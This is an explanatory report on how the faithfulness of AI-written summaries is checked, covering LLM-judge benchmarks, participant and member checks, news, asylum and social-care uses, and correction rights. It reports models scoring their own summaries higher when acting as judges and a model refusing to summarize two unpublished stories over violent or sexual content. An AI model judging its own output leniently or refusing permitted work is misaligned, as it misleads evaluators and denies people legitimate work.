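Google's benchmark FACTS Grounding uses only LLM judges to test whether a document supports a model's answer or summary, and its developers have published how often those judges are wrong. A judge must reject a response if even one claim lacks support, so the warehouse summary would score 0. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared possible judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

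The published rates imply that people had accepted 252 of the responses and rejected 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 bad responses and wrongly rejected 42 good ones. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. Accepting every response would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5, but would have caught no errors. Judges like these can be useful for comparing models over many responses, where some of their mistakes cancel out, but they are a weak basis for accepting or rejecting one set of minutes.

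### When models judge their own summaries

FACTS Grounding uses judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own output. In the 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues measured this tendency by having five models both write and judge summaries: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models summarized Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European Union laws in 24 languages.

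For 1,820 of these sources, three people each read the human summary and the five model summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness from 1 to 5 and ranked the six. The researchers admitted 167 of 787 applicants as raters after comparing their marks with those of experts. The raters' rankings produced the human win rates of 66% to 90%. The rates were higher, 70% to 95%, when the models judged the summaries and none judged its own.

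Raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but scored the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A single score for overall quality can conflate these qualities, so that a coherent summary gets credit for being faithful.

Letting the models judge their own summaries changed the scores considerably. The human lead over Claude in faithfulness was 0.49 points without Claude's verdicts on its own summaries and 0.26 with them. Since Claude was only one of five judges, it must have scored its own summaries more than a point higher than the other four did, on a five-point scale. The human summaries still led in faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 went from slightly behind them in coherence to slightly ahead. Excluding each model's verdict on its own summaries removes this bias, but not any preference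 the models may share for model-written text.

The researchers also checked whether the comparison unfairly favored the human summaries. Changing the prompts had little effect. Asking each model to correct its own draft reduced the human win rate in faithfulness only from 68% to 64%. When crowd workers wrote 120 new summaries without AI, the human lead in faithfulness and informativeness grew on all five datasets.

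The errors were often small substitutions. As a demonstration, the researchers had the models summarize the study itself. Claude reported eight linguistic measures when there were seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had. A reader who hadn't seen the paper would have had no reason to doubt these claims.

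The choice of evidence can change whether human or model summaries score higher. Liu and colleagues ran four claim-based checkers with both the source and web pages as evidence, and again with the source alone. With both, the human summaries scored higher on every dataset. With the source alone, they still scored higher on four datasets, but on science news they scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. The checkers had counted the journalists' background explanations as unsupported.

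None of the five datasets consists of conversations, so the study can't show whether a human minute-taker would have done better at the warehouse. It does suggest that length matters, and the transcript of an hour-long meeting is long. On science news, human summaries led in faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 points for the longest third.

### Where the benchmarks stand

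FACTS Grounding contains 1,719 tasks with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. After Google replaced the judges but kept the same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, still the best of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but most of the drop probably came from the change of judges. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter.

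The company Vectara has compared models on summaries since 2023. For the current leaderboard, each model summarizes over 7,700 articles, and Vectara's own detection model scores every summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the leaderboard opened, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Larger models that reason at length before answering did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then new, was at 13.6%. Rates generally rose with the length of the article. Vectara sells both the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because the articles are secret.

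The same model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed on 3.3% of Vectara's articles but on about 16% of the FACTS Grounding tasks, even under the older judges. The tasks differ, and FACTS Grounding also fails answers that are too vague. A "97% accurate" figure from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a company's product would do on the other, and even weaker evidence of how it would do in a meeting.

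Vectara has also tried to improve the checking. On FaithBench, an earlier benchmark of hallucinations in summaries, the best detectors were only about 50% accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced a successor, FaithJudge, which shows an LLM judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. The examples make the judge more accurate, but people have to find and mark the errors first, and they won't do that for an ordinary staff meeting.

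These leaderboards mostly leave out conversations. Vectara's articles cover ten subjects, including medicine, law, sport and finance, and SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara* notes that they are all in English. FACTS Grounding uses documents and sets of reviews from the web. A model could therefore lead both leaderboards and still often confuse Ben with Chloe. *MiniCheck*'s test collection does include summaries of dialogues, in two of its data sources.

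### What a high score can miss

A check that starts from the summary can't detect what the summary leaves out, so "Amara said the floor was wet" would get full marks from most of the methods above. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. One example that fails is a summary of a report on renewable energy which says only that wind power is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". This rule catches evasive summaries, but a full page of minutes that omitted only Chloe's denial would probably pass. Finding that gap takes a separate measure of coverage.

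Vectara, by contrast, doesn't count refusals to summarize an article towards a model's hallucination rate, so a model that refuses difficult texts could get a better rate. The company publishes the share of articles each model summarized, which lets a careful reader spot this.

Tone is even harder to check. "Chloe insisted there was no sign" and "Chloe said there was no sign" make the same factual claim, but the first makes Chloe sound defensive. An entailment model would most likely accept both. Task writers for FACTS Grounding had instructions to avoid questions about tone or an author's intentions. In the hotel study, phrases such as "a local gem" didn't count as errors even when the description contained nothing similar, because advertisements are supposed to flatter. But a flattering word about one side in an accident report could affect who pays.

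Such gaps matter more when software acts on the scores. In *LLM-ReSum*, a model rewrites its summary until the judge's marks are high enough or it runs out of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that this improved poor summaries by up to 33% in factual accuracy and 39% in coverage, and that people preferred the new version in 89% of cases. But the model only revises what the judge criticizes. If the judge accepts "Signs were in place" because of Ben's remark, the sentence stays and the final summary gets a high mark for accuracy.

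None of these methods can catch a transcription error either. If Chloe's "no sign" were transcribed as "a sign", they would count her line as support for "Signs were in place", but Chloe would see the mistake at once.

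## Asking people to judge summaries of their own words

Chloe can correct the mistake only if someone shows her the summary and gives her a way to object. A participant check does both. Its designer has to decide which participants to ask, how soon after the event to ask, and what they should do with the text. Participants might rate the whole summary, highlight incorrect passages, or check each claim and correct any errors.

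### Lessons from member checking

Interview researchers have used such checks for decades. In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba ranked member checking above every other way of making findings credible. The term covers two quite different tasks, correcting a transcript and disputing the researcher's interpretation of it. Linda Birt and colleagues (2016) complain in *Member Checking* that many papers mention the technique only as one item in a list of quality measures. In their own study of people with melanoma, they sent participants a synthesis of the findings several months after the interviews and invited comments and additions.

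Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, describe their check in more detail than most. After interviewing 21 employees of a Danish software company about the strain of adopting AI, they invited all 21 to a second interview about the findings. Twelve accepted, and each received a 15-page report to read beforehand. For each finding, the researchers asked whether it matched the person's experience, whether any interpretation was inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything was missing. Participants mostly agreed with the report. Their comments added some explanation but changed none of the findings.

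The employees' agreement could mean that the report was right or that they were being polite, as when one engineer said, "I agree largely with what has been said in the report." It is hard to tell researchers that they have misunderstood you after months of work. The report also described the employees as a group, so their agreement is weak evidence against misattribution. An employee could agree that people worry about code they didn't write, and never learn that the researchers had misread that employee's own interview.

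Another problem is that nine people didn't take part. Those who did included both heads of business units and the director of the company's AI programme. The test manager who had called the measuring of employees' AI skills "very offensive and uncomfortable" didn't take part, nor did a lead engineer who said the company was pushing people towards a certain level. This may be chance, since some critics of the programme did reply. But with a response rate of 57%, critics may also have been less likely to take part, and many checks have even lower response rates.

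Participants may also object to things that the summary got right. Suppose Dev searches the maintenance log after the warehouse meeting, finds Chloe's report and asks for "Dev had no record of a report" to be removed from the minutes. The sentence is faithful because Dev did say it, even though Dev now knows it was wrong. Amara may ask for vaguer wording than "I skidded into Chloe", which was easy to say among colleagues but looks like an admission in writing.

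A form can separate these cases by offering the answers "I didn't say that", "I said it but didn't mean it that way", "I have changed my mind" and "I would rather not have this in writing". The first is a complaint about faithfulness that someone can check against the recording. The second may point to an error that the recording can't confirm or rule out. The other two are reasons to add a note or leave something out, but they shouldn't count against the model that wrote the summary.

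### Marks, highlights and corrections

The warehouse summary shows how much the task matters. Suppose Chloe receives the three faulty sentences and does each possible task in turn.

| Task | Chloe's answer | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the whole summary from 1 to 4 | 1 | Which sentences are wrong |
| Highlight the errors | "The team agreed", "Ben said" and the sentence about signs | What the correct version is, and what is missing |
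| Accept or correct each claim | Accepts one claim, corrects three and can't judge one | What is missing |

She accepts the claim that the leak was reported on Monday. She rejects the claims that the team agreed, that Ben mentioned the report and that signs were in place. She can't judge whether water caused the accident, because she didn't see why Amara slipped. If the score is the share of claims she accepts among those she can judge, the summary gets 1/4, or 0.25. Without a "can't tell" option, she would have to guess at the fifth claim, and the score would be 0.2 or 0.4 depending on her guess.

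None of the three tasks reveals that the summary omits the collision, since nobody can highlight or correct a sentence that isn't there. Researchers have to ask about omissions separately, as Alami and colleagues did, and send the form to everyone who took part, not only the people the summary names. Some researchers instead use proxy raters, who judge a summary from their own opinion, but a proxy rater can't know whether Ben spoke about Monday.

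People asked to judge a summary on the same day still remember roughly what they said, but they may still be angry. A month later they have had time to reflect, but also to talk to one another and learn new facts. It makes sense for them to answer separately and before the summary circulates, because reading a faulty account may alter what they remember. A link from each claim to the recording helps whenever they are asked, since nobody remembers an hour of conversation word for word.

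### One mark at the end of an AI-led interview

A single rating is the check that takes the least effort, and software can ask for it without a researcher present. For *Conversations at Scale* (2025), Geiecke and Jaravel built a program in which OpenAI's GPT-4o interviews people by text chat. After up to about 30 questions, the AI interviewer asks respondents to rate how well the interview summarizes their views, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well).

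In August 2024 the researchers recruited 466 people who matched the US population in age, sex, income, ethnicity and politics, and asked them what made their lives meaningful. They randomly assigned some to the AI interviewer, while the others typed their answers into text boxes and then rated their own text. The interviews received an average rating of 3.58 and the respondents' own texts 3.45. In the days before France's 2024 legislative election, 422 people there talked to the AI interviewer about their vote, and those interviews averaged 3.31. The two countries' ratings aren't strictly comparable, because a 2 meant "partially" in the American version and "adequately" in the French one.

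The 3.45 is a useful baseline because it shows that people don't give full marks even to words they typed a few minutes earlier, perhaps because the subject is hard to put into words. A summary that its subjects rate 3.4 may be about as good as their own account, and a developer who expects 4.0 will look for errors that aren't there. Having some participants rate their own words on the same scale would give other studies a similar baseline. The American difference of 0.13 points is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but small.

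However, respondents were rating the interview, not a separate summary. The interviewer wasn't instructed to show them a condensed version of their answers, so they were rating a conversation they had partly written. A high mark suggests they had a chance to say what they thought, but it can't show whether a three-sentence summary would have reported their views correctly.

After the interviews, another model summarized transcripts so the researchers could look for themes, and a model also labelled each transcript with the things the person found meaningful, such as religion or pets. To check the labels, two research assistants read 38 transcripts and chose their own. The model's labels had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, compared with 0.75 between the two assistants. Some of these disagreements must have been about whether a passing remark counted as a major source of meaning.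 The respondent is the best person to ask about that, and one more question at the end of the interview would have been enough.

People may find it easier to be blunt with software than with a researcher. In the American study, 43% of respondents said they would prefer an AI interviewer next time and 19% a human one. One explained, "I felt like I could be more truthful." This is evidence about candour during the interview, but the experiment didn't test whether people also grade a program more harshly than they would grade a person.

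In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), 66 software professionals and students in Brazil spoke to a customized version of ChatGPT for 10 to 15 minutes, asked it for a structured summary of the interview and submitted that summary to the researchers. In a questionnaire, 60 of the 66 rated the experience positively. But the questions covered topics such as comfort, clarity and pace, and the researchers state that they did not measure how faithful the summaries were. They also didn't systematically collect the conversations, so nobody can now compare the summaries with what was said.

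People can submit a text without approving it. Two of the 66 participants submitted summaries about restructuring code, although they had indicated on their questionnaires that they did the project management interview. They may have ticked the wrong box or pasted the wrong text, but in either case submitting the summary didn't make them notice the mismatch. Asking participants to confirm or correct each statement first would have taken a few minutes and made the same procedure a participant check.

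### Nine writers and 25 unpublished stories

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers to judge separate summaries of their own short stories. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Four writers supplied five stories each and the other five supplied one each. All 25 stories were unpublished, so the models could not have seen them, or any discussion of them, during training.

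Between December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 to summarize each story in about 400 words. Claude's summaries averaged 373 words, while GPT-4's and Llama's averaged about 500. Llama could process only a few pages at a time, so for longer stories it summarized the parts and then combined the results. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one that involved sex and robbery.

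The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on coverage, faithfulness, coherence and interpretation of the story's themes. For faithfulness, 1 meant the summary included incorrect details and 4 meant everything in it was correct. The writers then ranked the three summaries of each story. Highlighting errors was optional because it took much longer, but seven of the nine writers did it, for a total of 69 summaries.

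| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 25 | 23 | 25 |
| Rated fully faithful | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Average faithfulness mark | 3.12 | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Faithfulness errors highlighted | 16 | 26 | 62 |
| Unsupported interpretations highlighted | 18 | 16 | 70 |

The percentages amount to 11 summaries for GPT-4, seven for Claude and two for Llama. Faithfulness had the lowest of the four average marks for every model. The writers preferred GPT-4's and Claude's summaries equally often, and the difference between the two models' marks was not statistically significant.

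Many of the errors concerned what characters did or felt. In one story, the narrator says on a mountain top, "The cold settled into me." The writer meant that the narrator died, but the summary said the narrator had decided to stay. Another summary said a character had a difficult relationship with their mother. The two were in fact close, and the difficulty was that the mother had nearly died of cancer. All three models received lower marks for their summaries of stories with unreliable narrators. In one of these stories, a man says that a woman he has met is "just like me", and GPT-4 reported as fact that she shared his desire for a simple life. "Signs were in place" also presents a claim as fact.

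Most of the 104 highlighted faithfulness errors would be hard for an outsider to find quickly. The writers needed about 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of a story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes because they had to read the story first. This time saving is the best practical argument for asking the people concerned. It would be smaller for a meeting, because Chloe heard the discussion once, whereas a writer may have revised a story many times.

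A writer also has more authority over a story than any participant has over an event. The writer decided that the narrator died on the mountain, whereas Chloe can't decide whether there was a sign. But the writer's authority is limited when judging whether a summary is faithful to the text. If a careful reader couldn't tell from the text that the narrator dies, a model that misses the death has failed to guess the writer's intention rather than misread the text.

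The highlights also show that a top mark doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. Summaries that writers had rated 4 for faithfulness, meaning that everything was correct, contained an average of 0.89 highlighted faithfulness errors. Those rated 3 contained about as many, at 0.87, while those rated 2 contained 1.32 and those rated 1 contained 3.33. The writers gave their marks before they highlighted anything, so some probably found errors only on the second, slower reading. Others may have considered a slip too small to affect the mark.

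Automatic checks were a poor substitute for the writers. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude the same four questions and compared the models' faithfulness ratings with the writers'. The correlation was 0.37 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for Claude. It was 0.20 for MiniCheck, the small claim-checking model, and −0.04, close to zero, for AlignScore, another model trained to compare two texts. Counting the word pairs that the summary shared with the story did better than MiniCheck and AlignScore, with a correlation of 0.28.

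The models also rated the summaries too highly. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. GPT-4 gave full marks to 64% of its own summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 44% of them. When GPT-4 checked every claim separately, each of the three models averaged 0.99 out of 1, even though the writers had highlighted almost four times as many faithfulness errors in Llama's summaries as in GPT-4's.

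These models are now almost three years old, and both the summaries and the automatic judges have improved since, so the percentages are out of date. The sample was also small, and four writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so their tastes and standards strongly affect every figure. The design is still a good model for a participant check. It uses unseen material, judges who know it thoroughly, a mark for each quality, and highlights that show the basis for each mark.

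### Different readers find different errors

Each summary in that experiment had only one judge. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a single judge, however well informed, will miss things. The researchers collected 32 short stories from Reddit and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write three summaries of each, 96 in all. The judges were outside readers, not the stories' writers.

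The results depended heavily on who those readers were. In a first trial, four workers from each of two hiring platforms labelled the summaries, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four approved it. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays for small tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork passed 64%. The researchers then had three groups read all 96 summaries in different ways. After discarding false alarms, they combined the errors the groups had found and counted 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful.

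| Readers | Task | Summaries flagged | Of the 60 unfaithful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers | Judge every sentence | 35 | 35 |
| Three of the researchers | Judge the whole summary, then settle disagreements | 43 | 43 |
| Three other freelancers | Consider errors suggested by GPT-4, then judge the whole summary | 65 | 50 |

The first group alone would have counted 63.5% of the summaries as faithful, when at most 37.5% were. The three freelancers in that group agreed almost perfectly (0.85 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but they had overlooked the same things, so their agreement was not the reassurance researchers usually take it to be. The researchers' own group found more errors, although its three members agreed far less at first, giving the same label to only 46% of the summaries.

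Several of the errors that only one group noticed were misattributions. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. In another, the narrator throws tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces her companion to do it. Readers overlook these errors because every person and event in the sentence appears in the story.

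Suggested errors helped readers find more real ones, but also misled them. Of the 65 summaries that the third group flagged, 15 were faithful. In one story, the narrator also suffers from a curse on his or her father. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call the narrator a victim of the curse, and the readers accepted this, although the narrator complains that a woman "cursed me to this life". A tool that proposes corrections to participants could mislead them in the same way. If it asks Dev, "Did you deny that anyone reported the leak?", a hurried yes would put a denial into the minutes that Dev never made. An open question, such as "What did you say about the report?", carries less risk but takes longer to answer.

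The choice of judges can also make the software look better than it is. Against the first group's labels, the best automatic method scored 67% and the researchers 69%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Against the combined list, the method scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The second comparison favours the researchers, because the list includes everything they had found. Still, the method detected only about half of the errors that at least one group had missed, and a developer who relied on the first group would not have found this out.

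For the warehouse meeting, this suggests asking all four people to check the summary sentence by sentence, then combining their objections instead of averaging their marks. Someone then has to compare each objection with the recording to remove false alarms, just as the researchers removed the third group's. If only Chloe notices the swapped name, a majority vote would keep the error in the minutes.

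### Journalists and their own outlets' reporting

News organizations have run the largest checks of this kind. In a first study, published in February 2025, BBC journalists judged how four AI assistants answered questions about the news using BBC reporting. A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), followed in October from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the broadcasters' association. For this study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

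Journalists from the broadcasters then judged 2,709 answers. They rated accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations, and whether the cited sources supported the claims. They also checked whether each answer separated opinion from fact, gave enough context, and attributed to their organization opinions it had not expressed. For each criterion they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know".

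They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no source, so it overstates how often an assistant misreported a source. Gemini raised the averages considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

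Only the BBC took part in both rounds, and in its results the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants produced the later answers in May and June 2025, and all four products have changed since, so the fact that the share fell is better evidence about today's assistants than either percentage.

These studies differ from a participant check because the journalist who judged an answer had not necessarily written the report behind it, and the assistants drew on several sources to answer questions instead of summarizing one article. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with AI assistants for readers and their report calls on policymakers to act. A journalist who feels that an assistant is taking the outlet's audience may be quicker to call an issue significant, much as Ben may be quicker to accept that signs were out. Publishing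 the answers with the journalists' reasons, as the report does for its examples, lets readers judge whether this happened.

One of those examples shows that an insider can catch errors that outsiders might miss. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Radio France segment, but altered a quotation from it and linked to a British newspaper's video instead. A reader with the transcript could have found both errors by checking the quotation and opening the link. The Radio France journalist also recognized that the programme was satire and that Gemini had presented its jokes as the broadcaster's reporting.

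## Letting people see and correct official summaries about them

British public services now use AI summaries in asylum claims, care and medical treatment. People whose cases depend on these summaries may not know they exist, and often have no way to see or change them. A broadcaster, by contrast, can publish a correction when it finds an AI assistant misquoting it.

### Asylum interviews

Asylum claimants in the UK explain in an interview what happened to them and why going home would be dangerous. A caseworker types a transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, have had a program called Asylum Case Summarisation that condenses these transcripts. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the program's model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the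 Home Office to suspend the program.

Asylum claimants have good access to the record of their interviews. The Home Office's guidance for interviewers, *Asylum interviews*, requires staff to send claimants the transcript, within seven days where possible, and a copy of the audio on request. The audio matters because the transcript may leave things out. *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a pilot study, reports that the transcript sometimes consists only of the caseworker's notes. But claimants may not see the AI summary, although they may correct the interview record, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

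| Text | Who sees it | What the claimant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | Home Office; claimant on request | Use it to prove an error in the transcript |
| Transcript | Caseworker, claimant and legal adviser | Send corrections |
| AI summary | Caseworker | Nothing |

It is as if Chloe could correct the warehouse transcript, but the insurer started from the three faulty sentences and she never saw them.

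The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers had an AI program and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Caseworkers with the program took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), Open Rights Group's legal opinion, objects that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the specialists measured accuracy, or whether the model had invented things or only summarized badly. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office analysed survey responses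 from only 26 people, so that 23% was probably six caseworkers.

Reviewers who sampled the decisions found their quality similar with and without the program. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so this result applies only to summaries an expert has approved. The trial can't show how caseworkers decide when a summary leaves out a threat or gets a date wrong.

### Fewer checks after the rollout

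Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. The specialists re-examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% and 15% are both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

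The comparison is rough because the standards differ. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Now a summary fails only if a specialist finds it useless for understanding the basics of the case or scores it 2 or less for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it omits the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a bad score there can't by itself fail a summary. That would make the new failure rate too low. If the specialists picked doubtful cases to check, though, the rate would be too high.

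The more important change is that far fewer summaries are checked. Open Rights Group estimates that 0.3% were, assuming about 70,000 cases in those four months. The Home Office hasn't published the number of summaries, so the true share may differ somewhat, but it is far below the pilot's 100%. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers could have reported about 10,000.

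Claimants can't check the AI summaries themselves. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. A successor confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants about the AI.

In its defence, the Home Office told the magazine WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to find their way around interview records and policy documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It added that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish new evaluations. By October 2026, the borders inspectorate had asked the campaigners for more information while it chose its subjects for next year.

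### Social workers' notes

A social worker who uses an AI note-taker can usually check it better than an asylum caseworker can, because the social worker was in the room. The tools have spread quickly. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, which found 85 local authorities using them in social care. Some official records ended up with false warnings that a person was thinking of suicide.

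The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 for its report *Scribe and Prejudice*, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organization for adult social care. Many social workers welcomed the time that AI transcription tools saved them. But the institute called the authorities' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that unreviewed notes could have serious consequences.

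Interviews with staff are a good way to learn how they use a tool, but they don't give a reliable count of its mistakes because social workers can describe only the errors they caught. A client would recognize a false suicide warning at once, but the institute did not interview clients. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, likewise find that researchers have begun to study staff attitudes but have largely neglected the public's.

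*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes 15 months of design work in Austrian nursing homes that involved both care workers (24) and residents (19). The prototype summarized 40 recordings of real care. Every summary contained something useful for the files and something inaccurate or irrelevant. Some of the errors were wrong inferences, which are hard to spot later because they sound like a professional's judgement. Trying the prototype on real care also revealed needs, including privacy and autonomy, that had not come up at earlier stages.

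A false warning in an AI visit note may pass into an assessment and then into a court file, and each new reader has less reason to doubt it. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools*, reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools poses "significant risks" for family justice. On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education published guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), but it is non-statutory, so it gives clients no new legal right to see or correct an AI note.

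### The same care record with the gender changed

Even a client who read every word of a summary would miss some faults. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarized both versions. Two were from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were from 2019, T5 and BART. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, an average of 48 per person, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

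The two versions of a record contain the same needs, so a difference that recurs across thousands of pairs has to come from the model. Llama 3 showed no signs of bias. *Gender bias in large language models (LLMs) in adult social care* (Rickman, 2024) reports that Gemma played down women's physical and mental health needs compared with men's. Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often about men. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives the example of an 84-year-old whose summary described a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility" when the notes were about a man, but called the person "independent" despite their limitations when the same notes were about a woman.

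A long care record may well support both descriptions, so both could pass a faithfulness check. The woman might even like being called independent. To realize that her version made her needs sound smaller, she would have to see the man's, which only someone with access to the model can produce. Participant checks therefore can't replace this kind of test, which the council or the supplier has to run.

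The test also has limits. If a model invented the same suicide warning for the man and the woman, comparing the two summaries would not reveal the error. The test measures wording, not the care people received, and the models tested are now old. Google replied that Gemma had since reached its third generation. The method also works only for details that should make no difference, so it would not suit nationality in an asylum transcript, where changing the detail would change the claim itself.

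The asylum pilot used a weaker test. It compared outcomes with and without the program for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but the Home Office says the numbers were too small to test for all characteristics.

### Patients and their medical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. According to CARE, 98% of general practitioners in the UK have access to one through a single supplier, Accurx, though they may not all use it.

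Suppose Chloe sees a doctor after the collision and says, "Amara skidded into me." If the note reads "Patient skidded on a wet floor", the doctor may sign it, since the cause doesn't affect the treatment of a bruised hip. But the cause matters to the insurer, because the note seems to show that Chloe fell by herself. Chloe is the most likely to notice the error and has the best reason to object.

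Patients found such errors long before AI scribes existed. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, published by Sigall Bell and colleagues in 2020, describes a large American survey in which patients who had read their doctors' notes reported mistakes in diagnoses, medical histories and medication. Some said that the note described a different patient. Some of the reported mistakes may have been disagreements with a correct diagnosis. Still, a study in which patients find mistakes in AI notes proves little unless a comparison group of patients checks notes that doctors wrote.

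The University of Oxford says evidence on patients' perspectives on AI scribes is scarce. Its own study includes observations in general practices, interviews with patients and clinicians, and a comparison of doctors' notes with AI notes. The fairest comparison would have patients check notes without knowing whether a doctor or an AI wrote them, and would account for length, because a longer note has more room for errors.

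### The right to correct facts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, people can ask an organization for a copy of the personal data it holds about them (Article 15). They can also demand that it correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, for instance by adding a statement of their own (Article 16). A summary of someone's interview is personal data, so both rights apply in principle. The lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group see a potential breach if the Home Office doesn't give claimants a chance to correct inaccurate summaries.

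To use these rights, a claimant has to know or guess that a summary exists. UK law also lets the Home Office withhold personal data where disclosure would harm immigration control. A correction made after the decision may be too late to help.

The right of access does not cover an official's legal reasoning. In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied to live in the Netherlands asked for the internal memos about their cases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the facts about them were personal data but the legal analysis was not. By that standard, a claimant could see "The claimant said police searched the house" but not the official's argument about whether the search amounts to persecution.

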